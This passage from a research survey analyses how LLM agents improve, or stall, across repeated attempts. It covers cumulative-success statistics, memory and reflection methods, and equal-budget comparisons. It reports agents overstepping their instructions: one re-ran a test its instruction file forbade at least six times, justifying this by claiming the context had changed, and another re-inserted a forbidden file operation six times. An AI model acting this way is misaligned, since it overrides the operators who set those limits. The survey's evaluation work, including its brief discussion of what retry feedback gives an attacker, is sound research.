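After three attempts, the agent with notes has a cumulative success rate of 33%, compared with 27% for the agent without notes. It is still slightly ahead after six attempts but falls behind on the seventh. After ten, the rates are 53% with notes and 65% without. More attempts would hardly help the agent with notes, because 45% of its chains fail at first and then get stuck, which limits its cumulative success to 55%. Bai and colleagues measured a small reversal of this kind on a set of 100 questions, where agents with notes led by one or two points up to the fourth attempt and trailed by one after the fifth.

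The conditional success rate in this example rises to 15% on the second attempt, then falls to 10% on the fourth and 1.6% on the tenth. The rate falls even though no chain gets worse after its second attempt. Stuck chains still have a 0% chance of success on each attempt and chains with useful notes still have a 30% chance, but the chains with useful notes drop out as they succeed, so stuck chains make up a growing share of those that remain.

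An operator who knew this could combine the two kinds of retry by wiping the notes after every second attempt. Each pair of attempts would then have a 23.5% chance of success, and five pairs together would have a 74% chance. That is better than ten attempts with notes kept throughout or ten attempts without notes.

### Why the first-attempt rate does not determine the chain

| Case | First attempt | Within 3 | Within 10 | Within 20 |
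|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty routes, no notes | 2% | 5.9% | 18% | 33% |
| Fifty routes, dead ends crossed off | 2% | 6% | 20% | 40% |
| Five stages, no notes | 0.24% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Five stages, progress saved | 0.24% | 2.9% | 42% | 89% |
| Possible wrong lesson, no notes | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| Possible wrong lesson, notes kept | 10% | 33% | 53% | 55% |

Among the agents with notes, the one with the lowest first-attempt rate has the highest cumulative success after twenty attempts. The first-attempt rate determines only one factor in the chain formula's product. If an evaluator knows only that h_1 is 2%, cumulative success within ten attempts could be anywhere from 2%, if every retry repeats the same mistake, to 100%, if the first failure reveals the answer.

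The pass@k curve can't replace the missing rates because it shows how much an agent gains from more independent attempts, and an agent that gains a lot from those may gain little from feedback. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, Yen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the improvement from four more independent attempts and the improvement from four more attempts with feedback.

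### Why the pass@k estimator fails for chains

The pass@k estimator averages over every way of choosing k of the n recorded attempts, which makes sense only if the attempts are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues' proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which requires a fixed number of independent attempts with the same probability of success, p. In a chain, the attempts come in a fixed order and their success rates can differ.

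Suppose the booking-program agent with notes fails twice and then succeeds. With n = 3 and c = 1, the estimator gives 33% for one attempt and 67% for two, even though the agent succeeded only on its third. The 67% comes from counting pairs such as the first and third attempts, as if the third session could have gone the same way without the notes from the second.

Stopping at the first success causes a further bias, even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose an evaluator repeatedly runs an agent with a constant 10% success rate, stops each series when it succeeds, and divides the one success by the number of attempts, n. The results would average 26%, because short series get the same weight as long ones. The estimator requires n to be chosen in advance, but in a retry chain n depends on when the agent succeeds.

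If every attempt were fresh, the estimator's assumptions would hold, but it would measure pass@k instead of the chain. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) simulates retries by reordering recorded attempts at the same task. The paper notes that the results predict future retries only if both follow the same probabilities. Records of fresh attempts do not meet that condition when future retries will use notes.

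To estimate how often a chain succeeds within k attempts, an evaluator has to run many chains from the beginning, with each chain's attempts in order, and calculate the share that succeed. This estimate is unbiased if every chain continues until it succeeds or reaches k attempts. Each chain counts as only one success or failure, even if it takes k attempts, so the evaluator may need many more attempts than for pass@k.

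If some chains end early for lack of money, the evaluator can estimate each h_t separately. Suppose 10 of 100 chains succeed on the first attempt, and 18 of the remaining 90 succeed on the second. The operator can afford a third attempt for only 60 of the remaining 72, and 6 of those succeed. The estimated rates are 10%, 20% and 10%, so the estimated cumulative success within three attempts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 35%.

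This calculation is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study before it ends. Statisticians call h_t a discrete-time hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same tools to study when agents end an episode. For retry chains, the method works only if the abandoned chains were as likely to succeed as the others. If an operator abandons the chains least likely to succeed, the estimate will be too high.

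### How a falling average can hide learning

Evaluators usually run chains on many tasks and report the average success rate at each attempt. That average can fall even while the agent is improving at every task, because the agent solves the easy tasks first. Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of oil exploration, where finding a given amount of oil took more and more effort over a century. Geologists may have become more expert, but the biggest and easiest fields tend to be found first.

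Huang gives an example where half the tasks have a success rate of 90% and half have 10%. The average on the first attempt is 50%. Only a tenth of the tasks that fail are easy ones, so the average when those tasks are retried is 18%, although no task has become harder. Whenever each task's success rate stays constant, the average falls from one attempt to the next by the variance in success rates among the unsolved tasks divided by their average failure rate. Here the drop is 0.16/0.5, or 32 percentage points.

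In Huang's data, the coding agent OpenHands, with no memory between attempts, solved 59.7% of 500 programming tasks within one attempt, 66.1% within two, 68.5% within three and 70.0% within four. The success rate among tasks still unsolved therefore fell from 60% on the first attempt to 16% on the second, 7% on the third and 5% on the fourth.

Suppose that in the 90% and 10% example, the agent learns from its first failure, and its success rate rises to 95% on the easy tasks and 20% on the hard ones. Its average on the second attempt is 27.5%. The agent has improved on every task, but its average has fallen by almost half. The improvement shows only when this average is compared with the 18% that a memory-free retry would achieve on the same failures.

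Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, made this comparison with real software bugs. Their agent succeeded in 60% of its first attempts. When they reran the failures with various records of what had gone wrong, it succeeded in 35% to 40% of them. A plain retry of the same failures succeeded only 30% of the time, so the drop from 60% does not show that the records did harm. The study does not establish that the records helped either, because none of the differences between the retries was statistically significant.

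A rise in the average is easier to interpret than a fall. Harder tasks accumulate among the failures, which can only lower the average or leave it unchanged, so a rise too large to be chance indicates that something improved between attempts. A fall may come from those harder tasks, but it could also have another cause, such as the agent's notes misleading it.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that earlier failures left in an agent's context make later attempts worse. His formula uses one success rate for the first attempt and a lower one for all the others. He applies it to Verdent's coding agent, which solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had a 76.1% chance of success, the expected figure within three would be 98.6%. The formula matches the reported result if the later rate is 11.3%, but Yang derived that rate from the result, so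 the match is not evidence for his explanation. Even if earlier failures had no effect, the same two figures would arise if the agent could solve only 81% of the tasks and succeeded in 94% of its attempts at those. Yang reports similar shortfalls for agents that started afresh each time, and attributes those to differences in task difficulty. One such agent solved 33% of tasks on the first attempt and 50% within five, where a constant rate predicts 87%.

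Records of people who keep trying show a similar mix of improvement and long runs of failure. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied grant applications, startup companies and terrorist attacks in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*. They measured the quality of failed attempts using, for example, reviewers' scores for grant applications. Within a run of failures, the second-to-last attempt was better than the first, although the evidence for startups was weak. Yet the runs lasted longer than either a constant chance of success or steady learning would predict.

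Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, a person either makes a new version or reuses the best one from the last few attempts. If the person looks back over too few attempts, good versions get lost, and quality stops improving after a few tries. If the number of attempts they look back over is above a threshold, quality keeps rising. Two people who start out alike can therefore end up with very different results if they are on opposite sides of that threshold. In all three datasets, people or groups who eventually succeeded after many failures had done no better on their first attempt than those who never succeeded.

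## What a failed session teaches and how memory carries it over

A failure improves the next attempt only if information from the failed session reaches a later session and changes what the agent does there. The failed session leaves a trace, a record of the agent's actions and the replies to them. Feedback marks the attempt as a failure, and the agent looks for the cause and writes a note. In a later session, the agent must find the note, read it and act on it. If any of these steps goes wrong, the next attempt may be no better than a fresh one, or worse.

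### From one attempt to the next

Written reflections go back to *Reflexion*, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues published in 2023. In that method, an agent attempts the task and an evaluator, such as a simple rule or another language model, judges the result. After a failure, a language model reads the trace and the verdict and writes a short account of what went wrong. The next attempt begins from the same starting state with that account in its prompt. The memory keeps only the last one to three accounts so that the prompt fits in the model's context.

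In one of the paper's examples, from the household text game ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it finds a mug and a lamp on desk 1, but it carries the mug to a second desk that has no lamp, tries twice to switch the lamp on there, and fails. The agent then writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On its second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

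This note's explanation is probably wrong. In the successful attempt, the agent again took the mug before using the lamp. Its real mistake the first time was walking away from the desk that had both. But the note also recorded where the lamp was, which was enough for the retry to succeed. A note can help by preserving facts even when the agent has misunderstood why it failed.

ALFWorld signals when a task succeeds but never when it fails, so Shinn and colleagues had to decide when to end an attempt. They ended it when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that restarted without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds, and its completion rate was 22 percentage points lower.

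A smaller experiment tested the parts of the method separately. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% with a single answer and 68% when it wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. It still solved 60% when it used the tests without reflecting, but only 52% when it reflected without tests, because it could not detect when a program was already correct and kept editing it. The gain and the drop are each four problems, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the method needs both parts.

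Feedback can also wrongly indicate success. On one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were incorrect, and the agent stopped trying to fix them because the tests had passed. It scored 77% on that set, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without the method. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on another set with or without reflections.

### What a note can look like

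A reflection describes one failure at one task, while other methods maintain a longer document. In the versions that Bai and colleagues tested against memory-free retry, a model rewrites the whole "cheat sheet" after every failure, while a "playbook" grows by adding entries. Rewriting keeps the text short, but each rewrite can lose something useful. Only adding entries avoids that loss but also preserves mistakes.

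Notes can also be code. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Voyager, an agent that improves small programs using error messages and its own checks, then stores the ones that work as building blocks for later tasks. Saved code is the kind of note most like the solved stages in the five-stage example, because a later session can run it without working out the solution again.

The drawback is that a stored procedure runs the same way even when circumstances have changed. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, a 2026 paper on memory for robots and other embodied agents, reports 93 failures in 510 test episodes. In 41 of those failures, at least a quarter of the positions the agent moved through were within a centimeter of a position stored in its memory. The agent reused stored positions in all 20 nut-tightening episodes, failing in six and succeeding in 14.

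The simplest kind of note is a list of things that do not work. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, using AIDE, an agent that enters data-science competitions. AIDE writes a program, runs it, and then writes more programs that repair or improve earlier ones, so its work branches like a tree. Normally, AIDE uses the error message from a crash only to repair the program that crashed, and other branches run into the same error.

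The researchers added a list that all branches share. Each crash adds a short record of the error and the code that caused it. If some branch finds a way around the problem, the list pairs the banned code with the replacement that worked. The prompt for every later program includes this list. When AIDE repairs a crash, it also gets the records most relevant to that error.

Au and colleagues ran AIDE on nine competitions, 90 times with the list and 90 times without it. Every run used the same language model and two hours of computing. They looked at bug streaks, which are consecutive programs that crash, and how quickly the agent got out of them.

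| AIDE | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Bug streaks fixed at the first try | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average tries to fix a streak | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Programs that hit a bug already seen in that run | 46% | 7.8% |
| Programs that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Runs with no valid result | 17 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

In one run without the list, 72 of 74 programs failed because the agent kept using an option that the installed software no longer accepted. In the matching run with the list, 31 of 39 programs worked, and the agent had time to build a much better model. Across all runs, the number of results good enough for a gold medal rose from 22 to 38.

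The comparison of 72.4% with 41.4% exaggerates how much the list helps with any particular bug. An agent with the list avoids known bugs, so its remaining streaks come from a different mix of bugs. The researchers also added fixed rules that abandon a branch after a timeout, which may account for some of the gain. With the list, 69% of runs produced a working program at the first step, compared with 3% without it. A list built from crashes should be nearly empty at that point, so the agent may have received some useful instructions in advance.

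The task also suits this kind of memory unusually well, because an option that the installed software rejects will fail every time, in every branch. A single crash therefore proves that the route won't work. The agent in the fifty-route example was error-prone, so it couldn't conclude this from one failure.

### A person as the memory

If an agent has no memory feature, an operator can carry lessons from one attempt to the next by reading the log and rewriting the prompt. The agent still starts each attempt with an empty context, but the attempts aren't independent, because the prompt contains what the operator learned.

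Amazon researchers used an agent to improve how a system groups similar books, one of two systems described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The agent ran more than 150 experiments, and between runs a human researcher updated a file of instructions and findings for it to read. The best result, a coherence score of 0.735, came after the researcher told the agent to combine information about books' content with data on customer behavior. People can also draw the wrong lesson, as when an earlier change of direction suggested by the researcher lowered the score from 0.692 to 0.633.

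People seem to match their remedies to their mistakes. *TEC* (2026), a collection of human trial-and-error records, includes 2,946 reflections that people wrote after failing. When they thought an answer had the wrong format, they planned to correct the format 57% of the time, and when they blamed an unreliable source, they planned to study the material more deeply 44% of the time. One person who was asked who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes" realized they had misread the question and succeeded on the second attempt. Two AI systems failed all five of their attempts at the same question, and two others needed four or five. One question can't establish a general advantage, but it illustrates what an operator might contribute.

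A human operator is slow, however. In one of the Amazon runs, eleven experiments in a row failed for the same reason before anybody stepped in. An operator may also know things about the task that the agent doesn't, in which case the next attempt benefits from that knowledge as well as from the record of the last attempt.

### How much the feedback has to contain

The Seq@K study by Yen and colleagues shows the value of such outside knowledge most clearly. They gave 16 models tasks from seven test sets, covering programming, instruction following, medicine, research writing and specialist reasoning. They usually allowed five attempts, each a single answer rather than a long session of tool use. By default, the prompt for each retry contained all the earlier answers and their feedback, so the model did not have to decide what to write down or search for a note.

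The researchers compared three kinds of feedback. Binary feedback indicates only that the model failed. Raw feedback is the grader's own output, such as the tests that a program failed or the requirements that an answer missed. The third kind is a critique by a language model that had access to the grading requirements in only some runs.

The gains from feedback were sometimes very large. DKR is a set of specialist reasoning tasks in which an answer must meet every requirement on a list. On 28 of these tasks, no model solved more than about 14% in five independent attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7% independently and 50% with feedback. Qwen3 Max solved none of 60 medical tasks in five independent attempts each, but solved half of them with the most effective feedback the researchers tried.

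The results for Opus on 30 DKR tasks show how the conditional success rate developed.

| Attempt | Tasks still unsolved before it | Solved on this attempt | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

With so few tasks, the rises and falls after the second attempt could be chance. But an evaluator who knew only the first row would have no reason to expect Opus to solve half the tasks by the end.

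Opus made this improvement with help from a critic that could see the grading requirements, which were hidden from Opus when it wrote its answers. The critic in these runs was also Opus, so the improvement did not depend on a more capable model.

To find out how much that information mattered, Yen and colleagues took all the requirements that a model's first answer had missed and measured what share its best later answer met. They combined the results of five models on 30 DKR tasks each.

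| What the model received after a failure | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the grading requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the grading requirements | 73.8% |

Independent retries repaired over a third of the requirements because answers vary and the measure counts only the best of up to four answers. Neither binary feedback nor uninformed critiques clearly improved on that. The difference between binary feedback and independent retries has a 95% interval from −11.5 to +5.8 points, so either could be somewhat better. Critiques informed by what the grader checks for doubled the repair rate.

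The results for programming are less one-sided, because some models can work out for themselves why a program failed. These are the success rates after five attempts on 40 problems from the HumanEval Pro test set.

| Model | Independent | Told only "failed" | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
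| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Sonnet gained 26 points just from seeing its program again and learning that it was wrong, while Qwen gained nothing. In the last column, the feedback again included information that the task withheld, in this case the expected output for up to two failed tests from the set that decides whether the program passes.

An evaluator who made only independent attempts would see little difference between these four models. In a simulation, Yen and colleagues picked a model using ten HumanEval Pro problems and then measured how well it did with feedback on other problems. The models they picked by independent attempts solved 71% of those other problems on average, while the models they picked by just three attempts with feedback solved 97%.

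This fits the near-zero correlation (−0.08) between gains from resampling and gains from feedback. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to +0.31, and 11 of the 26 combinations of model and test set gained nothing from extra independent attempts. But total success after five attempts has a correlation of 0.68 between the two methods, largely because both depend on how good the model's first attempt is.

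An inability argument therefore has to consider what feedback an attacker would get. A crashing program may print the line and type of the error, which is more like the failed tests in the table than a bare verdict. A login page that only rejects a password gives much less information. Few attackers will have anything like the critic in the DKR experiment, which in effect gives advice knowing how the work will be graded.

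### When the diagnosis is wrong

Without such an adviser, the agent must find the cause of the failure itself, and it can misjudge the cause in the same way every time. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle game in which the player moves screws between holes to release boards. If the player fills the last free hole without releasing a board, the level is lost. The game doesn't announce the loss, but further moves stop working.

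The researchers restored 24 lost positions and let GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, continue playing. In two thirds of the runs, the model mistook the rejected moves for missed clicks and tried clicking elsewhere. It recovered from only 8 of the 24 positions. When the prompt included one true sentence saying that the board needed recovery, it recovered from 23.

They then tested whether a record of the failure would help the agent when it restarted the level. It retried with no record, with the full history of the failed attempt, or with a summary it had written itself. None of the 126 retries, which included some by two other models, succeeded, and 79% of Sol's ended in exactly the same dead end as before. In all 24 summaries, the agent blamed the clicks or a lack of information. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out, and in 15 summaries it advised resuming the failed attempt.

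A correct diagnosis might not have been enough either. In 45 runs, Sol knew that the board was lost and restarted, but in 34 of them it created another dead end. These levels may be beyond the agent's ability to plan, whatever its notes contain. On another level, the human player in Zhang and colleagues' comparison filled the free holes and got stuck, then changed the opening moves and finished on the third attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which could also write and run code, repeated the same dead end in its first five attempts and finished on its eighth. This comparison covers only one person on one level, but it is consistent with an agent that remembers its moves without understanding why they failed.

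*BenchTrace* (2026) divides diagnosis into whether something went wrong, at which step, and why. Agents that got all three right were significantly more likely to avoid the failure later. Nearly all agents noticed that something had gone wrong, so noticing did not predict whether they would avoid the failure. Finding the right step was associated with doing worse, perhaps because an agent that knows where it failed but not why may change the wrong thing.

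Some methods try to keep the note closer to the evidence. In *Honest Lying* (2026), a program searches the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating. The agent must then explain those failures instead of giving its own version of events. This prevents it from inventing a failure, though it can still invent a reason for one. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the run it came from, so a later session can check the lesson before relying on it.

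### Lost details, ignored notes and notes followed too closely

A correct diagnosis can still lose its value when an agent summarizes it. Yen and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with a summary in place of the earlier answers. Success fell by 14.4 points on the medical tasks, 7.2 on research writing and 6.1 on DKR, but hardly changed on programming and instruction following. A summary may be adequate when one error matters, but too short when the next answer must meet many requirements.

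Au and colleagues saw a similar loss in ML-Master, another agent they tested. When they pushed it to adjust its models' settings more thoroughly, it wrote code that crashed. Its memory recorded the crash but not the cause, and the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach.

Agents also repeat failures that their notes clearly describe. The file that the Amazon researcher maintained recorded that 100 rounds of training caused overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, and included the instruction "do not re-test." The agent still tested 100 rounds at least six times over several runs. Chandran and colleagues report that it justified such repeats by arguing that the context had changed. They conclude that the file reduced repeated failures but did not eliminate them.

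In their other system, an agent put the same forbidden file operation back into its programs six times. The team stopped relying on written criticism and had a second model rewrite each program before it ran. That approach suits mistakes visible in the code, but it wouldn't have helped with the overfitting, which shows up only in the results.

How common such repetition is depends on what counts as the same failure. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an agent with a playbook through 500 tasks and found that 81% of its 142 failures resembled at least one later failure, judging by how similar the descriptions of the errors were across tasks. It did not compare the agent with one that lacked a playbook, so the playbook may have prevented many other failures that were never counted. *EvoLink-Bench* tested five agent frameworks on long series of connected tasks and found that saving new information did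 not reliably improve later work.

Agents can also trust their notes too much. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) identified 115 failures in which a coding agent's memory visibly led it to a wrong decision. The agents tended to treat an old solution as the answer to the current problem. They applied it to the wrong component, changed more than the task required, or kept to it despite contrary evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) likewise found that the agent had usually retrieved a relevant memory and then misjudged what to do with it. Stricter instructions to obey the notes might have stopped the Amazon agent's repeats, but they would probably make this problem worse.

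An accurate note can become false when the target changes. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents carried out a task whose details had changed since they last did a similar one. They succeeded 46% of the time when they drew on their own earlier work, and 88% of the time when they were instead given a history written by the researchers that included a step to check the result. The agents copied the checking step, which they rarely took on their own. An agent may therefore do much better with notes written by an evaluator than with its own.

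### Repairs that break something else

An agent may read the feedback, understand it, and still fail to produce a better attempt. In the Seq@K study, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its retries. On one problem, the feedback showed that the tests were calling a function the program did not define. In its fourth attempt, the model commented on the name mismatch but kept the old name. Sonnet 4.6 got the same feedback, renamed its function, and passed.

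Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge 842 revised answers. It labeled 22% as satisfying none of the requests in the feedback, 34% as satisfying some and 44% as satisfying all. A second model gave the same label to about 80% of a sample. Many answers that satisfied every request still failed, because the changes broke a requirement that the previous answer had met. This was most common in DKR and instruction following, where an answer must meet many requirements.

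In one DKR task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast under 18 requirements. Its first answer missed four of them.

| Attempt | Requirements missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 |
| 3 | 4, 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |

The model met each of the 18 requirements at least once, but never all of them in the same attempt. A score of success or failure would miss the progress in a retry chain like this one. Unlike in the five-stage example, where a solved stage stays solved, an agent that has to rewrite its whole answer each time can lose earlier progress while fixing something else.

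A repair that works may be luck. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested this by giving agents the same tasks on three occasions, with up to two full attempts each time. When an agent that saved lessons repaired a mistake, the repair held on the second occasion 77% of the time and through the third 67% of the time. For an agent that simply retried, the figures were 52% and 43%. Saving lessons made repairs more repeatable, but about half of the repairs made without lessons also held on the second occasion. A single success after a saved lesson is therefore little evidence that the lesson caused it.

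Whether a repair lasts matters a great deal for an assistant that does the same job every week, but less for an attacker, who may need to succeed only once.

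## Do informed retries beat independent ones at equal budget?

Extra attempts help an agent even without memory, so success on the sixth attempt doesn't prove that its notes helped. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol make eight separate attempts at each task on four websites from WebArena, a test set that imitates sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. On average, 64.3% of attempts succeeded, but the model solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once. A memory method that solved 73% of the tasks within eight attempts would therefore score about nine points above the single-attempt average, but no better than independent attempts.

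A fair test therefore compares an agent that learns from its failures with one that gets the same number of fresh attempts. Song and colleagues argue that anyone who claims an agent learns from experience should show that it beats direct retries with a comparable budget and the same criterion for success.

An equal budget can mean equal attempts, tokens or time. An agent that keeps notes spends extra tokens writing and reading them, so comparing at equal attempts favors memory more than comparing at equal tokens. Attempts are the relevant measure for an attacker whose target allows only a few tries, but an attacker with a private copy of the target is limited mostly by money.

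### Six attempts with and without notes

Bai and colleagues made the most thorough comparison at equal numbers of attempts. They gave three lightweight models up to six attempts at each task in two environments. In MiniWoB, which has 64 kinds of small browser task, they ran ten series of attempts at each kind. In WebShop, a simulated store where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, they used 100 shopping goals. This gave 740 cases per model and 2,220 in all.

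In every case, all the methods shared the result of a first attempt made without memory. If that attempt failed, the agent made separate notes for each method, the environment reset, and the remaining attempts began. Any difference between the methods therefore comes from attempts two to six. WebShop reset to the same goal each time, but MiniWoB supplied a new example of the same kind of task, so only notes about the general procedure, rather than a particular page, were useful there.

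Bai and colleagues compared memory-free retry with three note-taking methods: Reflexion's written reflections, the rewritten cheat sheet and the growing playbook. Other researchers had designed the cheat sheet and the playbook for streams of different tasks. Bai and colleagues adapted both to repeated attempts at one task, so the results may not reflect how well they work in their intended use.

| Solved within six attempts | No memory | Reflections | Cheat sheet | Playbook |
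|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

Each note-taking method beat memory-free retry in some cases and lost to it in others. Reflections scored 16 points higher than memory-free retry with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop and 4 points lower with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

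The evidence for the gains is stronger than the evidence for the losses. The 16-point gain has a 95% interval from +8 to +25, while the 4-point loss has one from −12 to +4, which includes zero. Six of the 18 comparisons in the table have intervals that exclude zero, and chance alone would produce about one. Four of the six are gains, three for the playbook and one for reflections, and the other two are losses for the cheat sheet with GLM. The results therefore support the claim that notes can help and that a bad format can hurt, but they don't show whether reflections or the playbook did any harm.

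On WebShop, reflections helped most where memory-free retries recovered few failures. GPT-5.4 nano failed 72 goals on its first attempt. Memory-free retries recovered 11 of them, and retries with reflections recovered 27. GLM failed 67 goals, of which memory-free retries recovered 17 and retries with reflections recovered 13. MiniWoB doesn't fit this pattern. Memory-free retries recovered almost the same share of failures for GPT and GLM there, about 54%, yet reflections raised GPT's score but not GLM's. Some models may write or use reflections better than others, but three models are too few to tell.

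The study didn't equalize token use. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano used about 78,500 tokens per goal with reflections and 21,700 without. Based on the average token use of a memory-free attempt, the difference would have allowed roughly 18 more such attempts at each of the 61 goals that memory-free retry left unsolved. Those attempts would have had to solve 16 of the 61 to close the gap. They might have, since five retries had already solved 11 of the 72 goals that the first attempt failed, though later attempts tend to solve fewer. The 16-point gain from reflections was therefore measured at equal numbers of attempts, and it could be much smaller at equal token use.

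### Hiding the notes some of the time

To find out how reflections on past failures can hurt, Bai and colleagues varied how often an agent saw them. The agent, based on GPT-4o mini, made up to six attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. It wrote a reflection after every failure, and before each new attempt a random draw decided whether its prompt included the reflections so far. In separate runs, the researchers hid them 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They compared these runs with one that always showed the reflections and one without memory.

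When the agent could always see the reflections, it solved 76.1% of the tasks by its third attempt and no more after that. When a random draw hid them a quarter of the time, it reached 81.3% after six attempts. Without memory, it reached 74.6%.

| Attempt | Reflections always shown | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 of 58 (28%) | 10 of 58 (17%) |
| 3 | 10 of 42 (24%) | 4 of 48 (8%) |
| 4 | 0 of 32 | 5 of 44 (11%) |
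| 5 | 0 of 32 | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| 6 | 0 of 32 | 4 of 38 (11%) |

The conditional success rate was much higher with reflections at first, and then it fell to zero. This kind of fall is expected when an agent learns the wrong lesson, as in the wrong-lesson example. The memory-free run solved 13 of the remaining 32 tasks, so at least some of them were within the agent's ability. Some of this difference is luck, though, because two memory-free runs would also solve somewhat different tasks, and the experiment has only one.

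The advantage of occasionally hiding the reflections is less certain than the stall. The lead of 81.3% over 76.1% is a difference of seven tasks, and its 95% interval runs from −3.7 to +14.2 points. On 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, the same schedules ended between 45% and 49%, no better than always showing the reflections (49%) or having no memory (50%).

Bai and colleagues also note that different schedules recovered different tasks. The best single schedule recovered 33 of the 58 ALFWorld tasks that failed at first, and all five together recovered 49. But the five together had up to 25 retries per task instead of five, so some of that increase comes from the extra tries, which the rest of the study controls for.

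The reflections made the agent repeat itself less often. In ALFWorld, it repeated the exact actions of an earlier failed attempt 38% of the time when the reflections were hidden and 11% of the time when it could see them. Across all the schedules, none of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, while 19% of the attempts with changed actions did, so changing actions was necessary but usually not enough. The high repeat rate also made memory-free retry a weak baseline here, since an agent that sampled with more randomness would waste fewer attempts on repeats.

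Bai and colleagues built a scheduler called VEX² to keep the benefit of notes without getting stuck. After each failure, a language model reads the record of all failed attempts and the number of attempts left. It then lists alternative plans, divides the remaining attempts among them, and writes guidance for the next attempt.

In one WebShop case, the agent had to buy foundation in the shade MN4. Its first attempt selected the right shade but the wrong product. The scheduler kept the shade, assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product for sensitive skin and two to rechecking the original, and ruled out an exact repeat. The second attempt succeeded. With reflections, the agent tried another product without selecting the shade, then returned to the original product for the other four attempts and failed every time.

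The scheduler scored higher than memory-free retry in all six combinations of model and environment. The gains were 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 on WebShop, with intervals above zero for DeepSeek and GPT but not for GLM. With DeepSeek and GPT on WebShop, it solved 16 and 17 goals that memory-free retry missed, and it solved every goal that memory-free retry did. However, it used 1.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens as memory-free retry, and with GPT it scored only about one point higher than plain reflections. The scheduler's inventors also designed the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the same models on the same tasks gained more from notes that kept alternatives open than from notes that did not. If one memory method shows no advantage over fresh attempts, another still could.

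### Retries within one long run

A correctness signal is the smallest piece of feedback an agent can get. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured its value in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, testing six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of hard tasks. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. Any correct submission counted as a success, so a model without the signal did not have to know which of its answers was right.

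These retries all happened within a single run. The model kept its earlier work in context, with a summary replacing the oldest parts when the context filled up, and nothing was reset between submissions. The study therefore tests whether a model does better when it knows that it has failed, not whether it can carry lessons from one session to the next.

| Gain from further submissions, in points | Without signal | With signal |
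|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +5.3 | +7.5 |

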